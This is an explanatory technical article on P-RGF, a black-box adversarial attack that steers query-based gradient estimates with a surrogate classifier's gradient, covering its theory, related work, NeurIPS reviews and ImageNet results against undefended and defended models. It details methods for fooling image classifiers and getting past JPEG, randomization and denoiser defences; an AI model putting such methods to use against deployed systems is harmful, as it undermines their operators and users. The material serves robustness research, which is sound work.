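# Black-box adversarial attacks guided by a surrogate model's gradient (P-RGF)

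## Attacking an image classifier without access to its gradients

P-RGF, the prior-guided random gradient-free method, makes an image classifier misclassify pictures when the attacker cannot see the classifier's internals. Cheng, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced it in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019). The attacker sends test images to the classifier under attack (the target model) and observes how its output changes. To choose more informative test images, the attacker also uses a surrogate model, which is a different classifier for the same task whose internals are fully visible. Researchers build such attacks to find weaknesses in models and to measure how robust defences are.

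The end product is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. To a classifier an image is a long list of numbers. Inception-v3, a network that many papers in this field attack, takes 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The attacker starts from an image x with the correct label y and looks for a nearby image that the target puts in any other class. (A targeted attack demands one particular wrong class, which is harder.)

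Two common norms measure how close an altered image is to the original. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values, so a few pixels can change a lot within the limit ε if the rest hardly change. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, so every value can change by up to ε. In their ℓ2 experiments, Cheng and colleagues set ε to √(0.001·D), where D is the number of input values and each value lies between 0 and 1. A change spread evenly over the image can then alter each value by about 0.03, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

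In each query, the attacker sends one input to the target and receives its output. With score-based access, the output is a score for each class. The attacker can use these scores to compute a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the target's confidence in the correct label falls. With label-only access, the target returns only the predicted class. P-RGF needs scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that a targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. It also reports that one commercial image filter charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

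### Climbing the loss when the gradient is visible

An attacker with full access to the target, the white-box case, can compute the gradient of the loss: for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into an attack. Despite the name it climbs the loss, by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η·gₜ)

Here xₜ is the current image, gₜ is the normalised gradient at that image and η is the step size. If a step moves the image beyond the permitted distance from the original, the projection Π brings it back within that distance. Under the ℓ2 norm, gₜ is the gradient divided by its length. Under the ℓ∞ norm, gₜ is the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every input value moves up or down by the full step. PGD comes from work by Mądry and colleagues and remains the standard benchmark attack for judging defences, according to *Adversarial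 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

PGD normalises the gradient, discarding its size and keeping its direction, so an attacker who cannot see the gradient needs only a rough estimate of that direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how rough the estimate can be. They gave a random 20% of the gradient's entries the correct sign and the rest random signs, and a single ℓ∞ step of 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

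### Borrowing a gradient, or measuring one

A transfer-only attack uses a surrogate model's gradient in place of the target's. The attacker downloads or trains the surrogate, runs PGD on it and submits the resulting image to the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network is likely to fool another, even one with a different architecture.

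When a transfer-only attack fails, it has no way to recover. Suppose an image had only three input values, the target's true gradient were (4, 3, 0), and the surrogate's gradient pointed along (0.6, −0.8, 0). The target's loss changes along that direction at a rate of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so each small step leaves the loss almost unchanged. A single measurement on the target would reveal the problem, but a transfer-only attack takes none while choosing its steps. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low success rates of such attacks to this lack of adjustment. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) report results consistent with this explanation. Their targeted PGD transfer attack on Inception-v3 had succeeded on 7% of images after 500 queries, and on only 9% after 15,000.

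A query-only attack uses no surrogate and measures the loss directly. The simplest method is the finite difference, which moves the image a small distance σ in some direction, queries the target, and divides the change in loss by σ to estimate the slope of the loss in that direction. Repeating this for each input value estimates the whole gradient but takes far too many queries. Inception-v3 would need 268,204 queries for one gradient (one for the unchanged image and one for each input value). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the more accurate two-sided version, which moves each value up and then down, and put the number of queries at 536,406. PGD may need hundreds of gradients per image, but both Cheng and colleagues and the *Prior Convictions* experiments stop at 10,000 queries, less than 4% of what one gradient requires even with the one-sided method. *ZOO* avoided computing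 full gradients by updating small batches of input values, starting with the important ones.

The random gradient-free method (RGF) gives up on the full gradient. It measures the slope along a few random directions and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [ (f(x + σuᵢ, y) − f(x, y)) / σ ] · uᵢ

Here f is the loss, the uᵢ are q random directions of length 1, and the fraction is the slope of f along each direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives steep directions more weight and reverses those that point downhill. The estimate takes q + 1 queries, however many values the input has.

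In the earlier example of the three-value image, the true gradient is (4, 3, 0). If the two random directions are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6), the slope along each is 2.4. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (1.44, 0, 1.92) and (0, 1.92, −1.44), which average to (0.72, 0.96, 0.24). This estimate is far shorter than the true gradient, but its length doesn't affect PGD. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.94, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

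Gradient estimates are much less accurate for real images. Cheng and colleagues use 50 directions in a space with 268,203 dimensions, which cover a far smaller share of the space than two directions do in three dimensions. The expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.014. An attack can still succeed with such estimates, since the small correct component adds up from step to step while the errors largely cancel, but it takes many steps and therefore many queries.

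Three query-only attacks from 2018 became the rivals that P-RGF had to beat:

- NES (natural evolution strategies), from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, is a close relative of RGF. It draws Gaussian directions, tests each one forwards and backwards, and feeds the estimate to PGD.
- The bandit attack, from *Prior Convictions*, carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next, because successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. A second version also uses a data-dependent prior: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attack can estimate one value per square tile and search far fewer dimensions.
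- AutoZOOM, by Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), tests random directions in a smaller space and expands each one to full image size, either with a trained decoder network or by ordinary image resizing.

*Prior Convictions* also shows theoretically that NES-type estimators are already close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Reducing queries much further therefore required prior knowledge of the gradient's direction.

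### The proposal

A surrogate model is an obvious source of such knowledge. P-RGF keeps the RGF formula but changes how the attacker draws the directions. Each uᵢ is now a blend of the transfer gradient v (the surrogate's gradient at the current image, scaled to length 1) and a random direction perpendicular to it. The attacker still measures the slopes on the target, which provides a correction that a transfer-only attack lacks. If v is useless on the target, the contributions along it tend to cancel in the average, and the random part still supplies some information.

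A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the directions lean toward v. The attack computes λ from an estimate of α, the cosine similarity between v and the target's true gradient, and updates λ as the attack proceeds. When the estimate is high enough, the attack uses v directly for that step, without random directions. The attack can also use the data-dependent prior by drawing the random part from a smaller space.

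Cheng and colleagues claim that P-RGF needs "much fewer queries" than the alternatives and reaches higher success rates. An attack can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other. Fooling the same images with fewer queries doesn't raise the success rate, and fooling harder images as well may raise the average query count, because that average covers only the images the attack fools. The journal version by Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, repeats both claims for P-RGF and for a related method, gradient averaging, which blends the transfer gradient with a finished RGF estimate.

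### How new was it?

Half a year before P-RGF appeared in June 2019, Brunner and colleagues had already used a surrogate's gradient to guide a query attack, one that sees only the target's predicted label. They built on the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it toward the original in small steps, trying random sideways moves to stay on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Their version blends each random move, weighted 1 − w, with the surrogate's gradient, weighted w. The attacker sets w beforehand, higher for a surrogate that transfers well, and they found that values up to 0.5 generally worked. They argued that a poor surrogate only slows this kind of attack down, whereas it makes a typical transfer attack fail completely. In their tests, adding the surrogate alone raised the success rate of targeted attacks within 15,000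 queries from 33% to 38%, a smaller gain than from either of the two other ways of biasing the random moves that they tried.

P-RGF's mathematics also had a precursor in *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018). Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues studied general optimisation problems where the true gradient is unavailable but a related one is available. They draw random test directions from a distribution stretched along recent surrogate gradients. With a single surrogate gradient, this distribution has essentially the same shape as P-RGF's. They also derived the best amount of stretch as a function of how well the surrogate's gradients match the true one. Because this match is usually unknown in practice, they fixed the mixing weight at one half in all their experiments and left estimating the match during the run to future work. Cheng and colleagues call this work similar but independent,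 and note that it did not address adversarial attacks.

A third group, Yan, Guo and Zhang, published *Subspace Attack* at NeurIPS 2019, the same conference as P-RGF. Their method takes the bandit attack and replaces its random test directions with the gradients of several surrogates, choosing one surrogate at random for each step. A search confined to those gradients can miss the adversarial example. Adding random directions did not help much in their experiments, so they randomly switch off parts of each surrogate network to obtain new gradients. P-RGF uses one surrogate and can still search in any direction. Yan and colleagues wrote that their method "for the first time, bridges the gap" between transfer and query attacks. This seems inconsistent with *Guessing Smart* unless the claim covers only score-based access. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision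 Models* (2026) refers to a growing body of work that adds outside priors to query attacks.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), Reviewer 2's main concern about the P-RGF paper was novelty. The reviewer said that *Guessing Smart*, by Brunner and colleagues, had already used the surrogate's gradient in a form "almost the same" apart from the adaptive weight. Reviewer 1 also knew of earlier work in the same setting but rated the originality highly because the new analysis was more theoretical and more general. In the published paper, Cheng and colleagues respond that Brunner and colleagues attack models that return only labels, while P-RGF uses loss values and derives the weight that the earlier method sets in advance.

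The second distinction matters more to the argument, and it holds against *Guessing Smart*. It is weaker against guided evolutionary strategies, which already had a derivation of the best weight. P-RGF adds a way to estimate the similarity α with few queries while the attack runs, so that the attack can use the derived weight. Whether this matters in practice depends on how it compares with a well-chosen fixed weight. Reviewer 2 objected that a fixed weight of 0.5 was too weak a baseline and suggested something like 0.05, which the published experiments include. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted the case for an adaptive weight but still asked when and how often the attack estimates the similarity. In the published paper, the attack estimates the gradient's length, the part of that estimate that takes the most queries, once every ten steps. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, all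 the reviewers ended up in favour of acceptance.

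## The theory of how far to trust the surrogate's gradient

Cheng and colleagues define the error of a gradient estimate, work out how that error depends on the weight λ, and solve for the value λ* that minimises it. λ* depends on the number of input values D, the number of test directions q, and the similarity α between the transfer gradient and the true one. The attacker knows D and q but has to estimate α.

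### Measuring the error of a gradient estimate

Since only an estimate's direction matters to PGD, the error rescales the estimate by the best possible factor b before measuring its squared distance from the true gradient:

L(ĝ) = min over b ≥ 0 of E‖∇f − b·ĝ‖²

Here ∇f is the true gradient, ‖ ‖ means length, and E is the average over the random draws. Expanding the square and solving for b gives

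L = ‖∇f‖² − (∇f·E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖²

L ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to ‖∇f‖² for a useless one. The quantity 1 − L/‖∇f‖² is close to the expected squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, because the estimate's length varies little from draw to draw. The expected cosines below are square roots of this quantity.

For a small enough σ, the slope along a test direction uᵢ is uᵢ·∇f, so each term in the RGF average is (uᵢ·∇f)·uᵢ. The way the attacker draws the test directions then affects the error only through the matrix C = E[uᵢuᵢᵀ], which describes how the directions are spread out. For any vector w of length 1, wᵀCw is the mean squared cosine between w and a test direction. Because every test direction has length 1, these values add up to 1 over any full set of perpendicular axes. Ordinary RGF gives each axis an equal share of 1/D.

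Theorem 1 of the paper expresses the error in terms of C:

L = ‖∇f‖² − (∇fᵀC∇f)² / [(1 − 1/q)·∇fᵀC²∇f + (1/q)·∇fᵀC∇f]

The theorem assumes the loss is differentiable at the current image, and it holds exactly in the limit as σ goes to zero. It reduces designing the attack to choosing C.

### Leaning the directions toward the surrogate

P-RGF gives the transfer gradient v a share λ. The attacker has no information about the other D − 1 axes, so they split the remainder equally:

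C = λ·vvᵀ + [(1 − λ)/(D − 1)]·(I − vvᵀ)

Drawing directions with this spread is easy. The attacker draws a random direction, subtracts its component along v, and rescales what is left to length 1. Call the result rᵢ. The test direction is then

uᵢ = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·rᵢ

The square roots keep the length of each sampled direction at 1. Setting λ = 1/D gives the same spread as ordinary RGF, and λ = 1 makes every direction equal to v.

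With this C in Theorem 1, the error as a fraction of ‖∇f‖² depends only on λ, α, D and q. Setting its derivative to zero gives two candidate values of λ, one of which never falls between 0 and 1. Checking the other candidate against the two endpoints gives the three-part formula:

- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2)
- otherwise, λ* = (1 − α²)·(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1)

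If α is negative, the attacker simply reverses v.

λ* rises with α and, as long as v is better than a random direction (α² > 1/D), falls with q. Both follow from a trade-off between noise and distortion. The average estimate equals C∇f, which exaggerates the component of the gradient along v. When α is large, that component really is a big part of the gradient, and exaggerating it does less harm. Testing more directions averages out random noise but leaves the distortion as it was, so a large q favours a small λ. As q grows without limit, λ* falls to 1/D, which is ordinary RGF. At the other extreme, with q = 1, the choice becomes all or nothing: the attack uses v alone if v is better than a random direction and avoids it otherwise.

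### Estimating α during the attack

α equals v·∇f divided by ‖∇f‖. The numerator is the slope of the target's loss along v, which takes one extra query to measure. The length ‖∇f‖ is harder, but it is a single number and much cheaper to estimate than the whole gradient.

The method uses the fact that the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector averages 1/D. The attacker draws S fresh random directions wₛ, measures the slope along each, and scales up:

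‖∇f‖ ≈ √[ (D/S) · Σₛ (slope along wₛ)² ]

Cheng and colleagues use S = 10, which gives a typical error of about 22% in the gradient's length if the loss is close to linear around the image. The length changes slowly enough to reuse for ten steps, so estimating α adds only about two queries per step on average.

### A worked example

For D = 270,000, roughly the size of an Inception-v3 input, and q = 50, the paper's setting, ordinary RGF reaches an expected cosine of √(q/(D + q − 1)), or about 0.0136. A single random direction typically reaches 1/√D, or about 0.0019.

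The formula's two thresholds are α ≈ 0.0019 and α ≈ 0.0191. Below the first, v is no better than a random direction, and P-RGF samples only perpendicular to it. Above the second, P-RGF returns v without sampling. It can rely on v at such a low cosine because RGF would need 99 random directions to reach 0.0191, nearly twice as many as the attack was going to test. A surrogate with α = 0.05 is as useful as about 677 random directions.

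The table shows what happens around and between the thresholds. RGF alone stays at 0.0136 throughout.

| α (cosine of v alone) | Random directions v is worth | λ* | Expected cosine, P-RGF | Expected cosine, gradient averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.010 | 27 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.015 | 61 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0203 |
| 0.020 | 108 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

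At α = 0.01 the surrogate's gradient v is almost perpendicular to the true one, and v alone is a worse guide than RGF. It still helps because it is about five times better than one more random direction. The weight λ = 0.013 has more effect than its size suggests, because λ is a share of the squared length. Each test direction therefore has a cosine of √0.013, about 0.11, with v, roughly 60 times what chance would give.

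λ* is also sensitive to q. For the same surrogate with α = 0.01, it would be 1 with 10 directions and 0.006 with 100.

### Why gradient averaging has the lower error

Gradient averaging, which the 2019 paper describes in an appendix and Dong and colleagues present as a full method, keeps the two sources of information apart. The attacker makes an ordinary RGF estimate with unbiased directions, scales it to length 1, and adds it to v:

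ĝ = μ·v + (1 − μ)·(RGF estimate)

Write β for the expected cosine between the RGF estimate and the true gradient, about √(q/(D + q − 1)). The error is then

L = ‖∇f‖² · [1 − (μα + (1 − μ)β)² / (μ² + (1 − μ)² + 2μ(1 − μ)αβ)]

and the weight that minimises it is

μ* = α(1 − β²) / [α(1 − β²) + (1 − α²)β] ≈ α/(α + β)

So each estimate gets a weight roughly proportional to its own cosine. Since v and the RGF estimate are almost perpendicular, the squared cosine of their combination is nearly the sum of their squared cosines. For α = 0.01, the combination's cosine is √(0.01² + 0.0136²), or about 0.0169. RGF alone would need 77 directions to reach this, 27 more than the 50 the attacker tested. P-RGF's 0.0146 is equivalent to only 57 directions, so it gains about 7 from the surrogate, roughly a quarter of the 27.

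P-RGF loses the rest because it measures v and the random part together. Every test direction contains the same amount of v, so every measured slope includes the same contribution from v. The RGF formula then multiplies the whole direction, including the random part rᵢ, by that slope. The contribution from v doesn't depend on whether rᵢ points uphill, so multiplying rᵢ by it only adds noise.

Because μ* never quite reaches 1, gradient averaging would always sample. To save queries, the method returns v alone once μ* exceeds a threshold c. Dong and colleagues set c to √2/(√2 + 1), about 0.586, so the method stops sampling at almost the same α as P-RGF. The 2019 appendix gives c as 1/(1 + √2), about 0.414, which is probably a misprint. With that threshold, the method would skip sampling at α = 0.01, where μ* is about 0.424, and return a direction worse than RGF's.

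There is an even simpler way to combine the measurements. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, build on a result by Florian Meier and others to show that the best estimate from a set of measured slopes is the projection of the true gradient onto the directions tested. If the attacker tests v and q random directions, all perpendicular to one another, the projection is each direction times its slope, added up. The expected squared cosine is

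α² + [q/(D − 1)]·(1 − α²)

In the example, this again gives about 0.0169, but it doesn't require λ, μ or any estimate of α, because the slopes supply the weights. The 2021 paper also calls this estimator PRGF, but states in a footnote that it differs from the 2019 one. λ* is therefore the best weight for one way of using a surrogate, which is not the most efficient way. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the idea to label-only access and also needs α only for its analysis. The attack itself measures each surrogate's direction separately on the target.

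### Does a better estimate make the search converge faster?

Everything so far concerns a single step. The 2021 paper proves that, for a simplified problem, better steps add up to a faster search. The problem is to minimise a function, which covers an attack if the function is the negative of the loss. The function must be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima) and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. The search may move any distance, but all points at least as good as the start must lie within some distance R of the minimum.

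If the expected squared cosine is at least a at every step, the expected gap to the minimum after T steps is at most

2KR² / (a·(T + 1))

where K depends on the step size and on how fast the gradient can change. For RGF, a is q/D. For the projection estimator it is the expression given above, which is never smaller than q/D, however bad the surrogate. A useless surrogate therefore costs one extra query per step and doesn't worsen the guarantee. A surrogate that kept α at 0.01 throughout would cut the number of steps in the bound by about 35%, and one that kept it at 0.05 would cut it by a factor of 14.

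Nothing guarantees this for a real surrogate, and the paper leaves bounding its α to future work. Its analysis is complete only for a different prior, the gradient estimate from the previous step. With that prior, the search matches RGF's best convergence rate, up to a constant factor, even when the step size is far too small. In targeted attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits, halving the step size raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596 for RGF, but only from 484 to 572 for the search that reused its previous estimate.

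The analysis has two acknowledged limits. It assumes an oracle that returns exact slopes, whereas an attacker gets approximate ones from finite differences. It also doesn't cover non-convex functions, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its input. The guaranteed improvement in a single step still holds without convexity, because it needs only smoothness, but the link from those improvements to the best achievable loss does not. The analysis also leaves out the requirement that an attack stay within ε of the original image.

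Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, prove a guarantee for smooth non-convex functions. They object that estimators like P-RGF's follow a reweighted version of the gradient. The worked example shows how strong the reweighting is: at α = 0.01, the average P-RGF estimate magnifies the component along v about 3,600 times relative to any other. Their own estimator starts from a guess m, based on the surrogate, and uses random directions to correct it:

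ĝ = m + (measured slope along u − m·u)·u

On average this gives the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the function, whatever m is. A good guess reduces only the noise.

However, their guarantee offers little improvement for the weak surrogates in the worked example. The speed-up depends on 1 − α², the fraction of the gradient's squared length that the surrogate leaves unexplained. At α = 0.05 that fraction is 0.9975, so the bound improves by about 0.25%. Halving the number of steps would require α of about 0.7. The guarantee also concerns reaching a point where the gradient is small, which is not the same as fooling a classifier. The experiments are on problems in fluid dynamics and chemistry.

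### One step's error and the whole attack's queries

λ* minimises the error of one step for a given q. An attacker wants to minimise the total number of queries, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose α = 0.015. P-RGF sets λ* to 0.025 and tests 50 directions, which raises the expected cosine from 0.0150 to 0.0163. Including the queries for estimating α, the step takes about 53 queries, where using v alone would take about 3. If the loss is locally linear, that is 8% more progress for nearly 18 times the queries.

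This doesn't mean that the attacker should always use v alone. The surrogate's errors may point the same way at every step, while random errors largely cancel. Moving in a wrong direction also uses up some of the permitted change to the image. The formula accounts for neither effect. It takes q as given, and q also sets the threshold above which the attack stops sampling.

The data-dependent prior draws the random part of each direction from a smaller space. If that space has d dimensions, the formula for λ* still has three cases, but d replaces D and there is one new quantity, A², the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the smaller space. The attacker estimates A much as it estimates ‖∇f‖, by testing random directions within that space. The sampling rule is now approximate, because v is generally not perpendicular to the smaller space. In the experiments, d is 7,500. With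 q = 50, the smaller space works better than the full one as long as it holds more than about 3% of the gradient's squared length.

If it held 10%, random directions alone would reach a cosine of about 0.026, nearly double the earlier figure. But P-RGF would then use v alone only above α ≈ 0.036, instead of 0.019, so better sampling would make the attack sample more often. Dong and colleagues observed this effect when they built v from two or three surrogates, weighting each according to slopes measured on the target. Adding the data-dependent prior increased the average number of queries. They explain that the gradient estimates became more accurate, but the attack was less often able to skip the q queries.

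## The authors' experiments on ImageNet classifiers

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 random images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attacked three undefended classifiers (Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three defended ones, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted and could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

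RGF and P-RGF both tested q = 50 directions per step. P-RGF also used 10 queries every 10 steps to estimate the gradient's length. Dong and colleagues confirm that their query counts include all the queries used to estimate α. The authors released the images, the target models and their code, which logs the outcome for every image.

The table shows the ℓ2 results on the undefended targets. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average number of queries, and (D) marks the versions that use the data-dependent prior.

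| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5% / 1,718 | 98.7% / 1,081 | 98.4% / 969 |
| AutoZOOM | 85.4% / 2,443 | 96.2% / 1,589 | 94.8% / 2,065 |
| Bandit | 92.4% / 1,560 | 94.0% / 584 | 96.2% / 1,076 |
| RGF | 97.7% / 1,309 | 99.8% / 749 | 99.6% / 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5% / 1,119 | 97.8% / 710 | 98.7% / 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 97.8% / 1,021 | 99.7% / 624 | 99.3% / 511 |
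| P-RGF, λ* | 98.1% / 745 | 99.6% / 331 | 99.6% / 265 |
| Gradient averaging | 97.9% / 735 | 99.7% / 320 | 99.5% / 250 |
| Bandit (D) | 97.2% / 874 | 94.9% / 278 | 96.8% / 512 |
| RGF (D) | 99.1% / 910 | 100.0% / 372 | 99.7% / 429 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 (D) | 98.2% / 1,047 | 99.7% / 634 | 99.5% / 552 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 (D) | 99.1% / 754 | 99.9% / 359 | 99.8% / 379 |
| P-RGF, λ* (D) | 99.1% / 649 | 99.8% / 250 | 99.6% / 232 |
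| Gradient averaging (D) | 99.2% / 644 | 99.7% / 239 | 99.7% / 240 |

### How many queries the surrogate saves

RGF, the same attack without a surrogate, is the best baseline for measuring the surrogate's effect. Under the ℓ2 norm, adding the surrogate cut the average number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the cuts were 37% to 49%. When both attacks also used the data-dependent prior, the ℓ2 cuts shrank to 29% to 46%, because RGF already needed far fewer queries with that prior.

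Some of these figures changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier results table, RGF needed 935 queries on VGG-16 and P-RGF needed 521. On ResNet-50 they needed 809 and 452. P-RGF therefore used 44% fewer queries on each model. The figures for NES, AutoZOOM and the bandit attacks did not change, and neither did P-RGF's reduction on Inception-v3, so a reduction of a little over 40% is the safer figure to remember.

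RGF also beat NES on every undefended target. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), Reviewer 1 wrote that the two methods should perform almost identically and that the gap "doesn't make sense". In their reply, also on the NeurIPS site, the authors explained that NES needs 2q queries for q directions because it tests each direction both forward and backward, while RGF needs q + 1. The backward test removes an error due to the curvature of the loss, but that error is usually small when σ is small.

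The medians that Dong and colleagues report fit this explanation well. The RGF and NES medians on these targets are all multiples of 51, which suggests that both methods spend 51 queries per step. NES would then test only 25 directions per step. Its estimates would have about 71% of RGF's cosine similarity with the true gradient, so it should need about 1.4 times as many steps. The medians correspond to 21 steps for NES against 16 for RGF on Inception-v3, 16 against 11 on VGG-16, and 14 against 10 on ResNet-50.

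The comparison with the bandit attack is closer. With the data-dependent prior, the bandit attack averaged 278 queries on VGG-16, compared with 331 for plain P-RGF and 250 for P-RGF with the same prior. But the bandit attack's median on VGG-16 was 82, against 180 for P-RGF with that prior. Under ℓ∞, the bandit attack had the lowest median of any attack in the 2022 comparison on all three targets. So it often needs fewer queries on a typical image, though it does worse on difficult images and has lower success rates.

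### The effect of leaving out failures

The average query count covers only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hardest images can look more efficient than it is. When the authors lowered the limit from 10,000 queries to 1,000 in the NeurIPS reply, RGF's average on Inception-v3 fell from 1,309 to 470. Its success rate also fell, from 97.7% to 56.4%, and the average dropped because the images that needed more than 1,000 queries no longer counted.

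One correction is to count each failure as 10,000 queries, roughly the number an attacker uses before giving up at the limit. On VGG-16, the bandit attack with the data-dependent prior then averages about 774 queries, slightly more than plain RGF's 768. P-RGF averages about 370, so it clearly wins on the target where it had appeared to lose.

The same correction, which includes the queries used on failed images, can also count against P-RGF. Dong and colleagues added NATTACK, a query-only attack from 2019 that learns a distribution of adversarial examples for each image. Under ℓ∞ on Inception-v3, NATTACK fooled 98.3% of images with an average of 1,101 queries, and P-RGF fooled 93.8% with 979. The corrected averages are about 1,252 for NATTACK and 1,538 for P-RGF. By this measure, NATTACK also does better than P-RGF on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50, while P-RGF with the data-dependent prior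 does better than NATTACK on all three models.

### Does the surrogate raise the success rate?

Adding the surrogate's gradient to RGF, which gives P-RGF, barely changes the success rate on undefended targets, at least with 10,000 queries available. Under ℓ2, the success rate rose by 0.4 percentage points on Inception-v3, about four images, fell by 0.2 on VGG-16 and stayed the same on ResNet-50. Under ℓ∞, it fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points on all three. P-RGF fools more images than NES, AutoZOOM and the bandit attacks under ℓ2, but RGF does too without a surrogate, so the surrogate can't be the main reason.

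NeurIPS Reviewer 3 objected that the improvement over RGF was not significant. The authors answered that 10,000 queries are enough for either attack to fool nearly every image. With a limit of 1,000 queries, P-RGF fooled 78.6% of images on Inception-v3, while RGF fooled 56.4%. This is a fair answer, but the higher success rate and the query saving are the same advantage, since P-RGF fools the same images with fewer queries and therefore fools more of them within a tight limit.

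The defended targets are a better test, because 10,000 queries aren't enough for the attacks to succeed on nearly every image. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Another randomly resizes and pads the image. The third, the guided denoiser, uses a neural network to remove noise from the image first. The table gives the ℓ2 results in the same format as before.

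| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomization | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5% / 3,126 | 19.5% / 3,259 | 50.3% / 3,569 |
| P-RGF | 61.4% / 2,419 | 60.4% / 2,153 | 51.4% / 2,858 |
| Gradient averaging | 69.4% / 2,134 | 72.8% / 1,739 | 66.6% / 2,441 |
| RGF (D) | 70.4% / 2,828 | 54.9% / 2,819 | 83.7% / 2,230 |
| P-RGF (D) | 81.1% / 2,120 | 82.3% / 1,816 | 89.6% / 1,784 |
| Gradient averaging (D) | 80.6% / 2,087 | 77.4% / 1,700 | 87.2% / 1,777 |

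P-RGF tripled the success rate against randomization and raised it by 20 points against JPEG compression. In both cases it used fewer queries per fooled image, even though it fooled more images. It added only one point against the guided denoiser, or six with the data-dependent prior. The data-dependent prior alone raised the success rate more than the surrogate alone did against JPEG compression and the denoiser. The ℓ∞ results follow the same pattern.

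The gains are probably large because the first two defences interfere with measuring slopes. The test step σ changes a typical input value by only about 0.0001, or a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. JPEG compression can round such a change away. Randomization makes the scores vary between identical queries, which can hide the difference the attacker is trying to measure. The surrogate's gradient doesn't depend on these measurements, although P-RGF still needs them to set how much weight to give it. The papers don't test this explanation.

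Reviewer 3 also asked for results on an adversarially trained model, one whose training included adversarial examples. According to the NeurIPS reply, ResNet-152's gradient hardly transferred to such a model, and P-RGF did about as well as RGF. The authors then switched to a surrogate that was also adversarially trained but had a different architecture. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, RGF fooled the target model on 31.7% of images with an average of 1,207 queries, and P-RGF did so on 64.7% with an average of 378. So a surrogate can greatly raise the success rate on a hard target if the attacker has one that resembles the target in the relevant respect, which here was adversarial training.

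### Where the saving comes from

The theory gives P-RGF an adaptive weight λ*, and the experiments compare it with fixed weights. The first fixed weight, 0.5, was a poor choice, because with the data-dependent prior P-RGF then needed more queries than RGF on all three undefended targets. Reviewer 2's alternative, λ = 0.05, gave the most accurate gradient estimates of any fixed weight the authors tried. The adaptive weight still needed fewer queries than λ = 0.05, by 27% on Inception-v3, 47% on VGG-16 and 48% on ResNet-50.

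However, the adaptive version has two advantages in this comparison. It chooses a better weight, and it skips sampling when the surrogate looks good enough, which saves 50 queries per step. The fixed-weight versions apparently never skip sampling, since their median query counts are all multiples of 51. Testing a fixed-weight attack that skips sampling under the same conditions would separate the two effects, but neither paper does this.

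Skipping the sampling seems to account for much of the difference. With λ = 0.05, the median attack took 11 steps on Inception-v3, 8 on VGG-16 and 6 on ResNet-50. The adaptive version's medians were 320, 182 and 132 queries, enough for at most six, three and two rounds of sampling. Unless the adaptive attacks finished in far fewer steps, many of their steps must have used the surrogate's gradient alone.

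The results for gradient averaging support the same conclusion. It needed fewer queries than P-RGF in 10 of the 12 comparisons on undefended ImageNet targets (three targets, two norms, with and without the data-dependent prior), though usually only slightly fewer. The saving comes from having a surrogate, checking it against the target and skipping queries when it is good enough. It doesn't depend on biased sampling, the feature that defines P-RGF, because gradient averaging's random directions have no bias toward the surrogate.

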